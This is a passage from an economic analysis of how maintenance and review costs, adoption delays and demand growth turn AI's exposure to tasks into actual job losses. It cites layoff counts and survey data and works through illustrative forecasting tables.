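Most firms in the American figures never got far enough to consider a price, so cost looks unimportant. Among firms that looked into AI seriously, more than a third found it too expensive. The shortage of expertise may also be partly a maintenance problem, because a firm without anyone who understands the system has nobody to maintain it. A bakery owner who says AI doesn't apply to the business may mean that it has too little work to make a system worthwhile.

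Neither survey separates upkeep from the purchase price. A survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, comes closest. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, found that 39 percent of small and medium-sized firms named maintenance costs as an obstacle to using digital tools, slightly more than the share that named a lack of time for training. The question covered all digital tools, not just AI, and the roughly 2,000 firms were customers of online platforms rather than a representative sample. Still, the result shows that owners notice maintenance costs when a survey lists them as an answer.

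Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes research on European firms in which compatibility with existing systems was among the main barriers to adopting AI, after a lack of skills. Saving on staff costs was only a secondary reason for adopting it. Firms that adopt AI for other reasons will tend to cut fewer staff, even where a cost test would justify cutting more.

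### Job losses so far

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total equals 0.15 percent of private-sector employees. The count excludes hiring freezes and posts that firms don't refill, but it may include layoffs that firms made for other reasons and blamed on AI. In June Goldman used its own model to estimate a net effect of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

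Lichtenberg reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo had added finance, telecommunications and administrative services to the affected areas.

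Employers' survey answers are consistent with AI having a small effect on jobs. About 96 percent of American firms using AI told the Census Bureau that it hadn't changed their headcount over six months, and the rest split evenly between increases and decreases. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms were more likely to have cut staff if they used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in their operations to support it. In Britain, 6 percent of firms that use AI to improve their operations reported a smaller workforce because of it, and 1 percent reported a larger one. If firms start to use AI more extensively, past changes in headcount will be a poor guide to future job losses.

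Young workers show the clearest losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. They allowed for changes that affected everyone at a firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that puts the shortfall for this age group at about 19 percent.

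Layoffs, by contrast, hit workers aged 35 and over hardest, and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Early figures may also look worse than the final outcome because job losses appear before job creation, as Esposito and Zhang found in November 2026.

### From exposure to lost hours

A forecaster can allow for upkeep by starting with an exposure estimate and reducing it in stages. The net share of an occupation's hours that AI removes is

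N = E × A × (1 − u)

E is the share of hours that AI could take over, A is the share of those hours that firms will find worth automating by the end of the forecast period, and u is the share of the saved time that goes to review and upkeep. The following numbers are only an illustration.

| Stage | Calculation | Share of the occupation's hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed | E | 50% |
| Worth automating | 60% of 50% | 30% |
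| Returns as review and upkeep | 20% of 30% | 6% |
| Net reduction | 30% − 6% | 24% |

Published exposure scores need some adjustment before they can be used as E. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, counted a task if AI could halve the time it takes, which is a lower standard than AI taking over the task.

A forecaster can find A by applying the yearly cost test to small, medium and large employers and weighting the results by each group's share of the occupation's hours. The 23 and 11 percent estimates for computer vision are examples, though they are for systems that each firm builds for itself.

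A trial is the best source for u. In the invoice example, people spent 700 hours a year on monitoring and corrections. If technicians cost $75 an hour, the $25,000 for updates and repairs paid for another 333 hours. Together, these equal 52 percent of the 2,000 hours saved, so setting u at 20 percent assumes a system that needs much less upkeep. If technicians and vendors' staff do all the upkeep, the original occupation loses the full 30 percent.

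Upkeep appears in both A and u, but it isn't counted twice, because in A it affects whether a firm switches and in u it affects how much paid work remains afterwards.

The final stage is to estimate the delay. Part of it is the wait for costs to fall, which is roughly ln k / ln g when all costs fall together. The rest is the time firms need to plan, install and test a system. Suppose the first firms switch two years after AI becomes able to do the work, and the others follow at an even pace over the next five.

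| Years after AI can do the work | Capability-only forecast | Adjusted forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 14.4% |
| 7 | 50% | 24% |

### Which assumption matters most

How a forecast should allow for maintenance costs depends on how far ahead it looks. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the others fixed. The share worth automating ranges from 23 percent, for separate vision systems, to 88 percent, for shared ones. The other ranges are guesses.

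| Input changed | Range | Net reduction after 5 years | Net reduction after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 14.4% | 24% |
| Exposed share of hours | 40% to 60% | 11.5% to 17.3% | 19.2% to 28.8% |
| Share worth automating | 23% to 88% | 5.5% to 21.1% | 9.2% to 35.2% |
| Saved time that returns | 50% to 5% | 9.0% to 17.1% | 15.0% to 28.5% |
| Delay before the first firms switch | 5 years to none | 0% to 24% | 24% |

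In a five-year forecast, the delay matters most, because it can move the result anywhere from zero to the full 24 percent. After ten years, the delay makes no difference in this example, and the result depends mainly on the share worth automating. That share depends largely on whether firms build their own systems or buy a shared service, so a long-range forecaster should spend more effort on that question than on refining exposure scores.

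In practice the inputs move together. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, which makes automation profitable for more firms, and sooner. Suppose better models raise the share worth automating to 75 percent, cut the returning time to 10 percent and shorten the delay to one year. The net reduction after five years would then be 27 percent instead of 14.4 percent, with the same exposed share. Varying one input at a time therefore makes the range of outcomes look too narrow.

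Firms may also switch to AI in bursts. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, found in decades of data that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Briggs expects AI to eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

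If that pattern holds for AI, maintenance costs may determine which tasks are profitable to automate, and many firms may automate those tasks when the next recession comes. A forecaster could give one schedule for steady growth and a faster one for a recession, which would be more honest than giving a single date.

### From hours to jobs

A fall in the hours needed for each unit of work isn't yet a fall in employment, because the amount of work can grow. If demand for what the occupation produces grows by q, the change in total hours is

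(1 − N) × (1 + q) − 1

If AI reduces the hours needed per case by a net 24 percent, the 25 percent growth in radiologists' caseloads means total hours fall by only 5 percent. Caseload growth of about 32 percent would cancel the reduction. By this calculation, Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been wrong even if AI had taken over a quarter of the work.

Demand could also stay flat. A firm doesn't receive more invoices because they have become cheaper to process, so rising demand wouldn't protect the clerks in that example. Even then, a fall of 24 percent spread over five years is just under 5 percent of the original workforce each year. If more people than that leave the occupation each year, firms could make the whole reduction by not replacing some of them. The people who would otherwise have been hired would then lose out, which fits the payroll evidence on young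 workers.

### Who is affected first

Because of the fixed costs, large employers adopt AI first for work that needs a connected system. About 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already use AI. Bianchini and colleagues cite official statistics in which the gap in AI use between large and small firms grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

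Firm size matters much less for work that a person can check at a glance and that doesn't need to connect to anything else. In the OECD survey, 76 percent of the small and medium-sized firms that use AI rely on simple, ready-made tools for isolated tasks, and marketing is the most common use. A shop that writes its own adverts with AI stops paying a freelancer or an agency, which probably helps explain why Goldman finds weak employment in marketing and graphic design so early.

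Small firms that adopt AI sometimes use it more thoroughly than large ones. In Britain, 17 percent of firms that use AI and have fewer than ten employees say they use it extensively, compared with 9 percent of those with 250 or more, although large firms are also less sure how much they use it. The difference may arise because small firms have fewer systems to connect and fewer people to persuade.

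Clerical work at small firms is likely to follow when vendors build AI into the accounting and booking software these firms already rent. Thousands of firms may then pass the cost test within a short time. Forecasters who watch only large employers could miss this, because each firm would cut only a few hours a week or one part-time post, without announcing a layoff.
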